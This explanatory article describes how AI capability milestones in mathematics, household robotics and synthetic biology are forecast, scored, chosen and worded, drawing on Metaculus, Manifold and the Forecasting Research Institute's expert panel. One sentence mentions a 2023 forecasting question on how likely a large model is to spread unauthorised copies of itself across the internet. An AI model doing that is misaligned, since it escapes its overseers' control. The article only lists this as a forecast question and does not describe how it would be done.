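# Forecasting AI capability milestones in mathematics, household robotics and synthetic biology

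## What a capability milestone forecast is

A capability milestone is a specified achievement by an AI system, such as winning a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, controlling a robot that does a household's chores, or designing a genome that works in a living cell. A capability milestone forecast gives a probability or a date for such an achievement. Researchers collect these forecasts from AI experts, people with a record of accurate prediction, and anyone who wants to bet on the outcome, and later compare the forecasts with what happened.

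Forecasters used to ask about general AI, meaning machines that match people at nearly everything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Müller and Bostrom's expert survey found roughly a 50% probability of human-level machine intelligence by midcentury, and that estimates have since moved earlier. Such forecasts are hard to check because the date is usually far off, and people who disagree about what counts as human-level may never agree that it has arrived.

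To make the general question more concrete, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave its expert panel three scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked what share of the panel would then pick each one as the best match to actual progress (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In the "moderate progress" scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job of up to five days and draft publishable novels, driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can, and robots can load a dishwasher in any American home. These capabilities could arrive at different times. If AI can do the software jobs years before robots can load the dishwashers, the scenario has no single arrival date, and each panel member will have to decide privately how much weight to give each part.

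Asking about the parts separately avoids this. Each achievement can have its own test and its own date, and different people need different dates. A mathematics department deciding how to train students has little use for a forecast about household robots, and an office that works on engineered pathogens may need neither a robotics forecast nor a mathematics one. Many researchers ask both kinds of question at once. The machine learning researchers surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for example, gave dates for human-level machine intelligence and for nearer achievements, such as an AI that writes a bestselling novel.

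Milestone forecasts don't settle questions about general AI, though. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers a survey in which people predicted AI test scores and other outcomes a year ahead. Those who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 predicted these outcomes about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can foresee fast-rising scores and still think general AI is far away, because they doubt that the scores measure it.

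The three domains differ in how results can be tested. In mathematics, a grader or a computer can often check an answer outright, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research by July 2026. Household robots do physical chores in homes that differ, so results depend heavily on which homes and objects the testers choose. Synthetic biology is the design or redesign of living systems, and a design made on a computer proves little until tests in a wet lab, a laboratory that handles biological materials, show that it works.

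### Three ways to ask about one achievement

Take a score of 85% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hundreds of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.) Forecasters can meet this milestone in three forms:

- Probability by a deadline: will an AI system score above 85% before 2028? The answer is one probability.
- Date of arrival: when will an AI system first score above 85%? The answer is a spread of probability over dates.
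- Score on a date: what will the best score be at the end of 2027? The answer is a spread of probability over scores.

All three kinds of forecast exist in practice. In Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?*, a betting market with some 230 traders, the price was 58% at one point. Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* put the probability of reaching the same milestone at 4% before 2026, 17% during 2026 and 49% during 2027, with the rest later. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of a score of about 66%, with half the probability between 52% and 78%.

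The forms fit together mathematically. Write S(t) for the best score that anyone has reported by date t, and T for the date on which the best score first passes 85%. On an unchanged benchmark the record can only rise, so

P(T ≤ t) = P(S(t) > 85%).

The answer to a deadline question is this one number. The answer to a date question gives the number for every date at a fixed score, and the answer to a score question gives it for every score at a fixed date. Answers to different types of question can therefore be checked against each other. The date market's first three figures sum to a 70% probability before 2028, compared with 58% in the deadline market. Both prices are from before any system reached the score, but they may be from different days, and the date market had only 11 traders, so thin trading probably explains the gap.

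The form of a question also determines how much a forecaster can learn afterwards. Metaculus ran a deadline question for the end of 2025, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved no. It would have resolved no whether the best score was 84% or 4%. According to Epoch AI's survey analysis, the score for that date was 40.7%, so a forecaster who had predicted a score could see how far off they were. Where nobody measures performance regularly, as with many household chores, a question writer may only be able to ask whether a milestone will be reached by a deadline, or when it will be reached.

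### Where the forecasts come from

Metaculus is a website on which people state probabilities directly, without betting. Its main figure, the Community Prediction, is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus also runs tournaments, in which many people forecast the same questions and compete on score. These tournaments can fail to reward accuracy on long-range questions. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, entrants had to answer such questions to qualify for prizes, but the questions would resolve only after the organisers had paid the prizes out. The organisers thought these might be the most important questions in the contest.

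On a prediction market people bet, and the price serves as the probability. Unlike on Metaculus, a trader bets that the true probability is higher or lower than the market's, as *Predicting the future with the power of the internet* explains. Suppose a share pays 100 if the event happens and costs 58. A trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to gain 12 per share, and buying pushes the price up. Manifold works this way with play money called mana, which users cannot convert to cash, according to Manifold's *FAQ*. The company argues that prestige is enough motivation and cites play-money sports betting as evidence. Anyone can open a market there, and *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold* explains that the person who opens it also decides how it resolves. This makes it easy to ask about odd or narrow milestones, but the resolution can depend heavily on one person's judgement.

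FRI recruits its forecasters. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters answered questions about catastrophic risk over four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Since June 2025, FRI has also run the expert panel that Murphy and colleagues describe, whose members answer new questions every month and earn prizes for accuracy.

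A superforecaster is a person selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The label comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran for a contest organised by a US intelligence research agency. They gave the label to the top 2% of their volunteers each year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Those contests were mostly about geopolitics, so whether the skill carries over to robotics and synthetic biology has to be judged from forecasts in those fields.

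One-off surveys are the oldest source of forecasts. Most ask researchers who have published at the leading machine learning conferences for dates or probabilities once, and pay them the same however accurate their answers turn out to be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the known faults: answers change with the wording, the people who reply may differ from those who don't, and a number in the question can pull answers towards it. Some surveys go to other groups. Epoch AI analysed one by the AI Digest, which recruited 421 people largely through social media and its newsletter, most of them fairly new to the field. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The Metaculus question on the same score had only 15 forecasters, and their median was about 25 points too high.

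AI systems now make forecasts too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest in which a team of ten Metaculus professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but leaves open how far this extends to less standard ones.

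### Scoring a forecast

Once a yes-or-no question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For a set of questions, the score is the mean of these squares (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*). The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so it is ln *p* if the event happened and ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

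Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone 20% and another gives it 60%.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 | 0.36 | −0.92 |

(Anyone comparing published figures should check which Brier score they have. The original version adds the squared errors for yes and for no, which doubles every Brier number in the table. The Good Judgment Project's contest used that one.)

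Both rules are "proper": a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest belief. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

and only the first term depends on the report, so the best report is *p* = *q*. Not every sensible-looking rule passes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* tries out a rule that simply awards the probability given to the correct outcome. Asked whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who says 5% then averages 0.80, and one who honestly says 17% averages 0.72.

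The Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A Brier score can't get worse than 1, but a log score can get worse without limit. Moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. This matters for milestones that many people dismiss as impossible, because a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity if the milestone is reached. Metaculus prevents this by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%.

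If the milestone in the table happens, the 60% forecaster scores far better, but the 20% forecast may still have been right, since events with a true 20% chance happen one time in five. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If the true chance was 20%, the 20% forecast had an expected Brier score of 0.16 before the outcome was known, against 0.32 for the 60% forecast. The outcome is still evidence for the 60% forecast, because it was three times as probable on that view. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour the 60% forecaster by three to one.

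Telling good forecasters from lucky ones therefore takes many questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sound 70% forecast and a poor 60% one, which are hard to tell apart because each question yields a single yes or no. By a rough calculation, it takes about 90 independent questions to distinguish a ten-point gap like that from chance at two standard errors.

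AI milestones rarely come in such numbers, and they are not independent, because one better model can reach several at once. In the AI Digest survey, for example, four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for AI models during 2025. Three resolved yes. The fourth, on persuasion, did not resolve either way because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework. The median forecasts on the three that resolved were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which gives Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The mean is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three ratings by one company in one year are too little evidence to conclude much.

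A simpler check for forecasts of dates and scores is the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the outcome fell. Over many questions, a good forecaster's outcomes should land below the 25th percentile about a quarter of the time and above the 75th about a quarter of the time. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) concerned the informatics olympiad, a programming contest for school students. One reading of the community forecast had the middle half of its probability between March 2025 and June 2027. The question resolved to 3 February 2025, below the 25th percentile. The FrontierMath score of 40.7% also fell below the 25th percentile of its Metaculus forecast, which began at 52%. A low percentile means that AI moved faster than forecast on a date question, but slower on a score question.

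Among resolved date questions, AI will tend to arrive ahead of forecast even when the forecasters were unbiased, because these questions resolve soon only if the event happens soon. If the event is late, the question stays open and can't be scored yet. The olympiad question, for example, could have stayed open until 2079.

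## How organisers choose which milestones to ask about

Organisers need questions that resolve soon if they want to score forecasts soon, but the achievements people most want to know about may be decades away. Metaculus faced this problem in its tournament *Forecasting AI Progress*, which opened in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes. (The survey of machine learning researchers with the same title is a separate project.) Three of the six members of the tournament's advisory board worked at OpenAI, and the others included the manager of Stanford's AI Index, which collects statistics on AI.

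The tournament had three rounds of about 30 questions each. According to Metaculus's published rules, entrants forecast AI benchmarks and other indicators for a date six months after the round opened in the first round, 12 months after in the second and 24 months after in the third. They had two months to forecast in each round, and to win a prize they had to answer every question in it. The largest sum, $20,000, was for the five best forecasters across all three rounds, so nobody could win it by answering only the questions they knew most about.

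These horizons suit benchmark scores, which can change in any month, much better than they suit a general household robot. If almost all forecasters think such a robot is more than two years away, they will forecast "no" and get nearly the same score.

Each round covered longer ranges with compulsory questions that would resolve too late to count towards the prizes. The organisers of *Forecasting AI Progress* kept these questions to study how accuracy changes with the time horizon, but a careless answer did not affect an entrant's chance of a prize. Metaculus also offered $6,500 for the five best essays on the long-term future of AI, to be judged on insight and reasoning. Judges can award an essay prize without waiting decades for the outcome, but they may reward a persuasive essay that turns out to be wrong.

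### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI plans to survey its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. FRI looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies. It also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. None of the four expert groups is specifically for roboticists or biologists.

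Some of the questions come from panel members, and the experts who agreed to take part differed from those FRI invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at top AI labs, compared with 18% of invitees. FRI reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the overall results hardly changed, but reweighting can't correct the choice of questions.

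FRI gives three principles for the panel. The first is accountability, meaning that forecasts should be detailed and checkable enough to show who was right. The second is "the wisdom of well-chosen crowds", meaning a range of views from people at the top of their fields. The third is relevance to decisions, meaning that the forecasts should help policymakers plan.

Each monthly survey, or wave, has five or six questions, usually on one theme. The first three waves were about AI progress in general, science, and the adoption of AI. Later ones covered AI research, security and geopolitics, the economy, robotics, risks and benefits. FRI takes ideas from academic papers, policy reports, prediction websites, the public writings of leading AI figures, its academic advisers and the panel itself, and works out how each question could resolve. Its five categories of question are capabilities, adoption,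 effects on society, inputs such as investment, and scenarios that combine several outcomes.

FRI also uses one wave to find questions for the next. In Wave 1, it asked members to describe, in their own words, the main cognitive limitations of AI in 2025 and those that experts would name by 2030. It grouped the most common answers into seven limitations, including shallow reasoning, poor long-term memory and limited ability in robotics. Wave 2 then asked what percentage of the panel would call each one a serious limitation at the end of 2030. FRI will poll the panel to find out. Similarly, members described barriers to AI adoption in Wave 2 and made forecasts about them in Wave 3.

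This method can produce questions the organisers would not have thought of, and it doesn't require a published dataset. But it favours common opinions. An important limitation that only one member mentioned in Wave 1 would probably not have become a question.

### What makes a question worth asking

Organisers often choose a milestone for what it might indicate about something larger. In Wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that performance on hard coding tasks may show how far AI could help to improve AI. The AI Digest survey had a similar aim, and according to Epoch AI it helps to track a view of the future in which automated AI research causes a surge in capabilities and serious risks. The relevance of such questions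 depends on the theory behind them. If computing power turns out to be the bottleneck in AI research, for instance, a high coding score will be less informative than FRI hoped.

A good question should also draw very different forecasts from people who disagree about AI progress, because its outcome is then stronger evidence about whom to trust. If one group of experts gives a milestone an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, reaching it favours the first group by four to one. With forecasts of 55% and 50%, the ratio would be only 1.1 to one.

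For forecasts of quantities, Murphy and colleagues measure disagreement by pooling the members' probability distributions and splitting the variance of the result in two:

Var(*X*) = E[Var(*X* | *i*)] + Var(E[*X* | *i*]),

where *X* is the quantity and *i* is a panel member picked at random. The first term is the members' average uncertainty about their own forecasts. The second measures how far apart their expected values are. Suppose two experts expect benchmark scores of 40% and 60%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. Both terms are then 100, so disagreement accounts for half of the variance. Across the LEAP questions that allow this calculation, disagreement accounted for 51%.

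The answer should also be uncertain when people forecast it, but fast progress can reduce that uncertainty while a survey is still open. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The benchmark measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of software task, in human working time, that the model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, which made the question much easier for anyone who answered after that.

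Organisers can combine short and long horizons by asking about several dates at once. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for the best FrontierMath score at the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Once the earliest answer is known, FRI can see what the most accurate members predicted for the later dates. FRI's 2022 tournament on long-term risks allows a similar comparison. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* uses 38 questions from that tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. LEAP's designers want to investigate whether people who are accurate over three years are also accurate over thirty, which is still unknown.

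Organisers can also repeat a long-range question to see how opinions change. In both Wave 1 and Wave 8, LEAP members rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who took part in both waves, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in about nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. It is too early to tell whether these changes made the forecasts more accurate.

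### Does available data skew the choice?

Organisers want data to give forecasters a baseline and to settle each question later. This creates a risk that they will ask about whatever somebody already measures. If so, mathematics should get more questions than robotics or biology, because it has benchmarks with clear scores.

LEAP's first three waves had 16 forecasting questions and two free-text items. Leaving aside the general scenarios, seven of the forecasting questions were connected with mathematics, robots or biology, several of them only loosely.

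| Question | Domain | Existing numerical source? |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Mathematics | Yes, benchmark scores |
| AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Mathematics | No, a single event |
| Scores of open and closed models | Partly mathematics | Yes, benchmark scores |
| Share of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | Robots | No official figure |
| Robotics as a serious limitation of AI | Robots | No, panel opinion |
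| Share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs | Biology | No, someone must judge which drugs count |
| Share of papers that engage with AI, in medicine and two other fields | Partly biology | Yes, a published study |

Three of the seven questions in these domains had an existing numerical source, as did four of the other nine, including ones on employment and private investment. That left nine of FRI's 16 questions without one, or eight if estimates of AI's electricity use count as a source. More mathematics questions than robotics questions had a source, but with two or three questions in each domain the difference means little. None of the 16 asked specifically about household robots or the design of organisms, although FRI later devoted a wave to robotics.

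FRI had no ready-made data for its driverless car question, so it estimated a baseline. It divided Waymo's reported 250,000 paid rides a week, about 36,000 a day, by an estimated 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day in the US, which gave 0.27%. The baseline was rough because the Waymo figure was from April 2025 and the total was for 2024, but it was good enough for a question about whether the share would reach, say, 5% or 20%.

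Later waves also mixed topics that have regularly published figures with topics that don't. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), covers five topics, four of which have such figures: deaths from three diseases, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction. Only two of the six risk questions in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) have them. One uses cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, and the other uses an index of democracy. FRI also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, which has no past figures to extrapolate from.

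Published questions can't show what organisers wanted to ask but gave up on. A better source is a long public list of AI questions compiled in 2023 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The compilers included questions they thought might be impossible to resolve, and rated every question's importance from one to three stars. The list opens with questions about the speed of AI progress. The first 85 questions include three on mathematics, one on robots in a loose sense and none on biology. The mathematics questions are about when AI will reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, how much computing power it will take to train that AI, and when AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The robot question is about when the first 10,000 fully self-driving cars will be sold.

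Anyone can look up medal thresholds and car sales, but the computing power might have to be estimated, and the Millennium question is about a single event. All four questions got one star, so having data didn't make a question a priority. The compilers' interests more likely explain why they left out household robots and biology. Missing data can't explain it, since the same 85 questions include how likely a large model is to spread unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. The compilers included self-driving cars as a test case for danger, reasoning that if nobody can build a car that drives as well as a human in all conditions, probably nobody can build an AI that destroys the world.

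The counts from both lists therefore give little support to the idea that data determines which domains get questions, but the 2023 list suggests that data affects which questions reach a tournament. Fifteen of its 85 questions had three stars. The compilers marked only five of those 15 as a good fit for a forecasting tournament. They marked seven as possibly unresolvable or too difficult to resolve, including one on how long it will take to get from automating 15% of labour to automating 60%. They called the boundary between these categories "fairly arbitrary" and expected that Manifold could take more of the questions than Metaculus because its standards are looser.

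The available data also affects what a question measures. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wanted to know how far AI would spread through science. An existing study had counted papers whose abstracts contained AI-related keywords, so FRI asked forecasters what a repeat of that study would find for physics, materials science and medicine in 2030. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many forecasters gave low numbers because they thought AI might become so ordinary that scientists would stop mentioning it in abstracts, just as they don't mention using a computer. If so, a low count in 2030 could mean either that few scientists use AI or that nearly all of them do.

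People can misunderstand even a question that asks for a simple percentage. In Wave 3, FRI asked what share of school lesson time American pupils would spend using AI tools, but left the question out of the analysis because so many people misread it.

### When a benchmark runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This is awkward for long-range forecasts. If people predict a score for 2031 and AI systems reach 95% in 2027, there is little left to find out, and the benchmark's owner may stop testing new models.

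FRI designed its FrontierMath question to keep the forecast tied to one fixed test, even if mathematicians have lost interest in that test by 2031. The question covers the three easier tiers of problems that existed in April 2025, when the best score was 19%, and excludes the harder fourth tier that Epoch AI was adding. If Epoch AI changes the original problems, FRI will pay for tests on the old version. If nobody reports a score in the year before the resolution date, for example because systems have passed 90%, FRI will settle the question with advice from at least three outside experts. It can also adjust or reject a score if a model has trained on the problems.

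Other questions are harder to protect from benchmarks becoming too easy. Wave 3 included a question about the average scores of the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a set of benchmarks. Suppose the closed models score 60% and the open ones 40%, and a few years later the scores are 98% and 96%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to two, but that may only be because the benchmarks no longer have enough problems that are hard for either group. The set included FrontierMath's fourth tier as a separate score, which delays this effect but doesn't remove it.

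The 2023 list has a similar problem. One question is whether progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, will stall for four years before any model scores 100%. The compilers suggested counting an improvement of less than two percentage points as a stall. Once the record passes 98%, an improvement of two points is impossible. Models could then become far more capable and still count as stalled because the last few questions take four years to get right. Another question, with three stars, is whether by 2029 there will be a better way to assess models than question-and-answer benchmarks.

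Like some other benchmarks, LiveCodeBench Pro avoids saturation by adding new problems, but its changing problem set makes forecasts harder to interpret. The median expert in Wave 4 predicted a best score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set for the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute says that its question will now resolve to at least 33%, though later sets may be harder. According to a comment below that report, the hard set had just 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the previous leaders one each. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points, and one unusually easy set could determine how the question resolves.

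METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so forecasters can keep predicting longer horizons. But METR still has to find tasks long enough for the best models to fail, and it needs to know how long those tasks take people. A horizon of several weeks would be expensive to measure because someone would have to spend weeks on each task.

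## How a milestone is worded and settled

Once organisers have chosen a milestone, they write its resolution criteria, the rules that decide how the question resolves. Two strangers who disagree about AI should be able to apply the criteria to the same events and get the same answer, so the criteria are usually much longer than the question.

### What resolution criteria contain

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked LEAP members whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. People use "AGI" for many levels of ability, so FRI defined the term for the survey.

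| Part of the criteria | FRI's AGI question |
|---|---|
| Systems that count | Commercially available ones |
| Task | Economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Performance bar | Better than the comparison worker on at least 90% of those tasks |
| Human comparison group | Professionals at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance |
| Permitted cost | Up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
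| Evidence | Whatever persuades the panel |
| Deadline | Before 2100 |
| Who decides | LEAP members, if more than half agree that AGI exists |

A change to any of these parts can change the answer. For their 2030 scenarios, Murphy and colleagues count a capability only if the computing costs no more than a suitable 2025 professional would earn in the same time. A system that costs three times as much as a worker could qualify as AGI and still not count towards the scenarios. The comparison group matters as much as the cost limit. In a footnote to its article on the AGI results, FRI paraphrases the threshold as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of tasks. That is a much higher bar than the 90th percentile, since an AI could outperform 90% of accountants and still do worse than the best one.

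Forecasts about deadlines need careful reading too. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date was 2050, but that date assumes that it happens at all. The chance of a majority by 2050 is therefore only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It reaches 50% somewhat later, between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

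Many criteria also need a rule about human help. In Murphy and colleagues' "moderate" scenario, robots load dishwashers without human guidance, but in the "slow" one they may need it occasionally. Without such a rule, people would disagree about whether a demonstration counted if an employee steered the robot from another room.

### Rewriting a vague question

Two people could settle the question "Will AI be able to do a biologist's job?" differently in 2030. One might answer yes after seeing an AI system plan excellent experiments, while the other might answer no because the same system can't pick up a pipette.

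Biologists may track birds, grow cells or spend all day at a computer, so the question writer can start by choosing one kind of project, such as altering baker's yeast to make twice as much of a food pigment. The AI plans the work and interprets the results, while technicians handle the yeast. The test does not cover manual skill, fieldwork, teaching or the choice of what to study, so an AI could pass and still be no use to an ecologist.

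"As well as a biologist" could mean as well as a new graduate or a Nobel laureate, so the question needs a comparison group and a performance bar. The writer gives the same 30 projects to the AI and to ten biologists with doctorates and at least two years of laboratory experience. The AI must succeed in at least as many projects as the biologists. A project succeeds if pigment output doubles within 12 weeks. This criterion doesn't measure how interesting the results are, although a failed project that reveals something new can be worth more to a biologist than a successful one.

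The writer requires technicians to follow both sides' instructions without giving advice, because they might otherwise fix a bad plan without saying so. The writer also caps the AI's computing costs at a biologist's pay for the same work. These rules exclude a system that needs a minute of human advice per project, or one that costs twice as much as a biologist, though many laboratories would be glad to have either.

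That leaves the eligible systems, the evidence, the deadline and the judges. The full question might read:

> Will an AI system succeed in at least as many of 30 yeast projects as human biologists in a test published before 2031? Each project succeeds if the yeast's output of a given food pigment doubles within 12 weeks. The AI system attempts all 30, and ten biologists with doctorates and at least two years of laboratory experience attempt three each. Technicians follow both sides' written plans without giving advice. The AI's computing costs may not exceed a biologist's pay for the same project. The system must be open to outside testers who have no financial stake in it. Three molecular biologists, named when the question opens, settle disputes by majority vote. If nobody publishes such a test in time, the question resolves no.

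The two strangers would now almost always agree on the answer, but the question covers much less than a biologist's job. They would also have to ignore any capable system that a company keeps private. Somebody also has to pay for 60 laboratory projects, and if nobody does, the question resolves "no" regardless of how good AI has become.

Chance can still decide the result. If the AI and the biologists both have a true success rate of 50%, the AI will equal or beat the biologists' total only about 55% of the time. An AI with a true rate of 40% will pass about one test in four. If five groups run the test independently, this weaker AI has roughly a three-in-four chance of passing at least once, and one pass is enough to settle the question as yes. Counting only the first published test would reduce this problem, but a company could still run the test privately and invite outsiders only when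 it expects to pass.

### How questions go wrong

People who write forecasting questions about AI have discussed at length on internet forums how those questions fail. The simplest failure is ambiguity. For example, it is unclear whether McDonald's automated waiters' work when it installed ordering screens, because a screen takes the order but is less attentive than a good waiter. The 2023 question list for Open Philanthropy addresses this problem because several of its questions are about the share of labour that AI will automate. It counts a close substitute as automation, and it makes the comparison with the hours people worked in 2023 to produce the same kinds of output.

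A question can also have clear terms but no rule for resolving the result that occurs. Suppose a question resolves yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. An article then reports that the software wins on recordings of staff meetings and loses in most other settings. One reader will say the article meets the condition, and another will say the software is still worse than people. To prevent this dispute, the writer would have needed to name the recordings in advance.

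Sometimes the rules give a clear answer that defeats the question's purpose. A question about whether a government will nationalise an AI lab could resolve yes if the US government nationalised General Motors to rescue its car factories and the company had a research division for self-driving cars. A question about deadly incidents in the South China Sea, meant to measure military tension, could resolve yes because a warship accidentally ran over a fishing boat.

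Other questions depend on something the writer didn't mean to ask about. Researchers held a yearly contest for programs that play the video game Angry Birds, but few people took an interest, and the results got worse in some years. A forecast of superhuman play was therefore mostly a forecast of whether anyone with enough money and skill would try. Similarly, someone who predicted in 2000 that a program could teach itself superhuman Othello by 2020 might have been right about the technology and still lost if nobody had built the program.

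If a question sets an extreme threshold, such as AI doing 100% of jobs, a few odd occupations may determine the date. FRI's AGI definition partly avoids this by requiring only 90% of the tasks in each occupation, but it still covers "every" mainly non-physical occupation, so one unusual profession could delay the milestone.

Question writers can prevent some of these failures by adding other ways for a question to resolve yes. One question was whether a neural network would score 70% on a set of school mathematics problems that DeepMind published in 2019. It could also resolve yes if a council of experts was 95% sure that a competent lab could build such a system, or that a result on another benchmark was equally impressive. The question could then resolve yes even if nobody tried the DeepMind problems, but the outcome could depend on the council's judgment.

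According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, small changes in wording can also alter forecasts, sometimes so much that even a group's combined answer may be a poor guide. FRI found an extreme case in 2023, in forecasts of the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered with odds and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

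### Why a forecast is not the probability of the capability

Even with good criteria, AI may have a capability when the question resolves no, or lack it when the question resolves yes. The probability of a yes is

P(yes) = P(capable) · P(recognised | capable) + P(not capable) · P(wrongly recognised | not capable),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have the capability by the deadline. If it does, there is a 70% chance that whoever settles the question will recognise it. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance of a mistaken yes. Then

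P(yes) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.

Under a proper scoring rule, this forecaster should answer 40%, despite believing the capability has a 50% chance. Someone certain that AI will be capable should answer 70%, and someone certain that it won't should answer 10%. The question therefore makes their disagreement about AI look smaller than it is.

A reader who sees only the published 40% can work backwards:

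P(capable) = (P(yes) − *w*) / (*r* − *w*),

where *r* is the chance of recognition if AI is capable and *w* is the chance of a mistaken yes if it isn't. The result depends heavily on both.

| Published forecast | *r* | *w* | Implied probability of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 17% |
| 40% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0 | 80% |

Forecasters rarely publish their estimates of *r* and *w*, and members of the same panel may disagree about them. A published probability is therefore only the probability that the question will resolve yes. With the original figures, a yes resolution raises the probability that AI has the capability from 50% to about 88% (0.35/0.40), and a no lowers it to 25% (0.15/0.60).

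A milestone may be reached but not recognized for reasons unrelated to AI. FRI's question about a Millennium Prize Problem, for example, can't resolve yes until the Clay Mathematics Institute, which sets the prizes, reports a solution. The institute has a waiting period, so the question could resolve no even if a correct proof exists before the deadline. Similarly, Murphy and colleagues put the share of recent US drug sales from AI-discovered drugs at 0%, but note that the true figure could be higher because companies don't fully disclose how they find drugs.

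### Who settles the question

A regularly published figure leaves the least room for argument. FRI will settle its employment question with data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. But researchers can revise their figures. When FRI asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, it showed people a baseline of 2% from a study of workers. A later version of that study implied a midpoint of 4.1%, so a forecaster who started from 2% could lose points because of the revision. If the data stop appearing, many of FRI's questions fall back on the advice of outside experts, as its FrontierMath question does.

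Manifold lets the question's author decide the outcome of its market on household robots. This is quicker, and the author can deal sensibly with cases that nobody foresaw. But traders then have to predict the author's judgement as well as the technology, which is easier if the author answers questions about borderline cases early.

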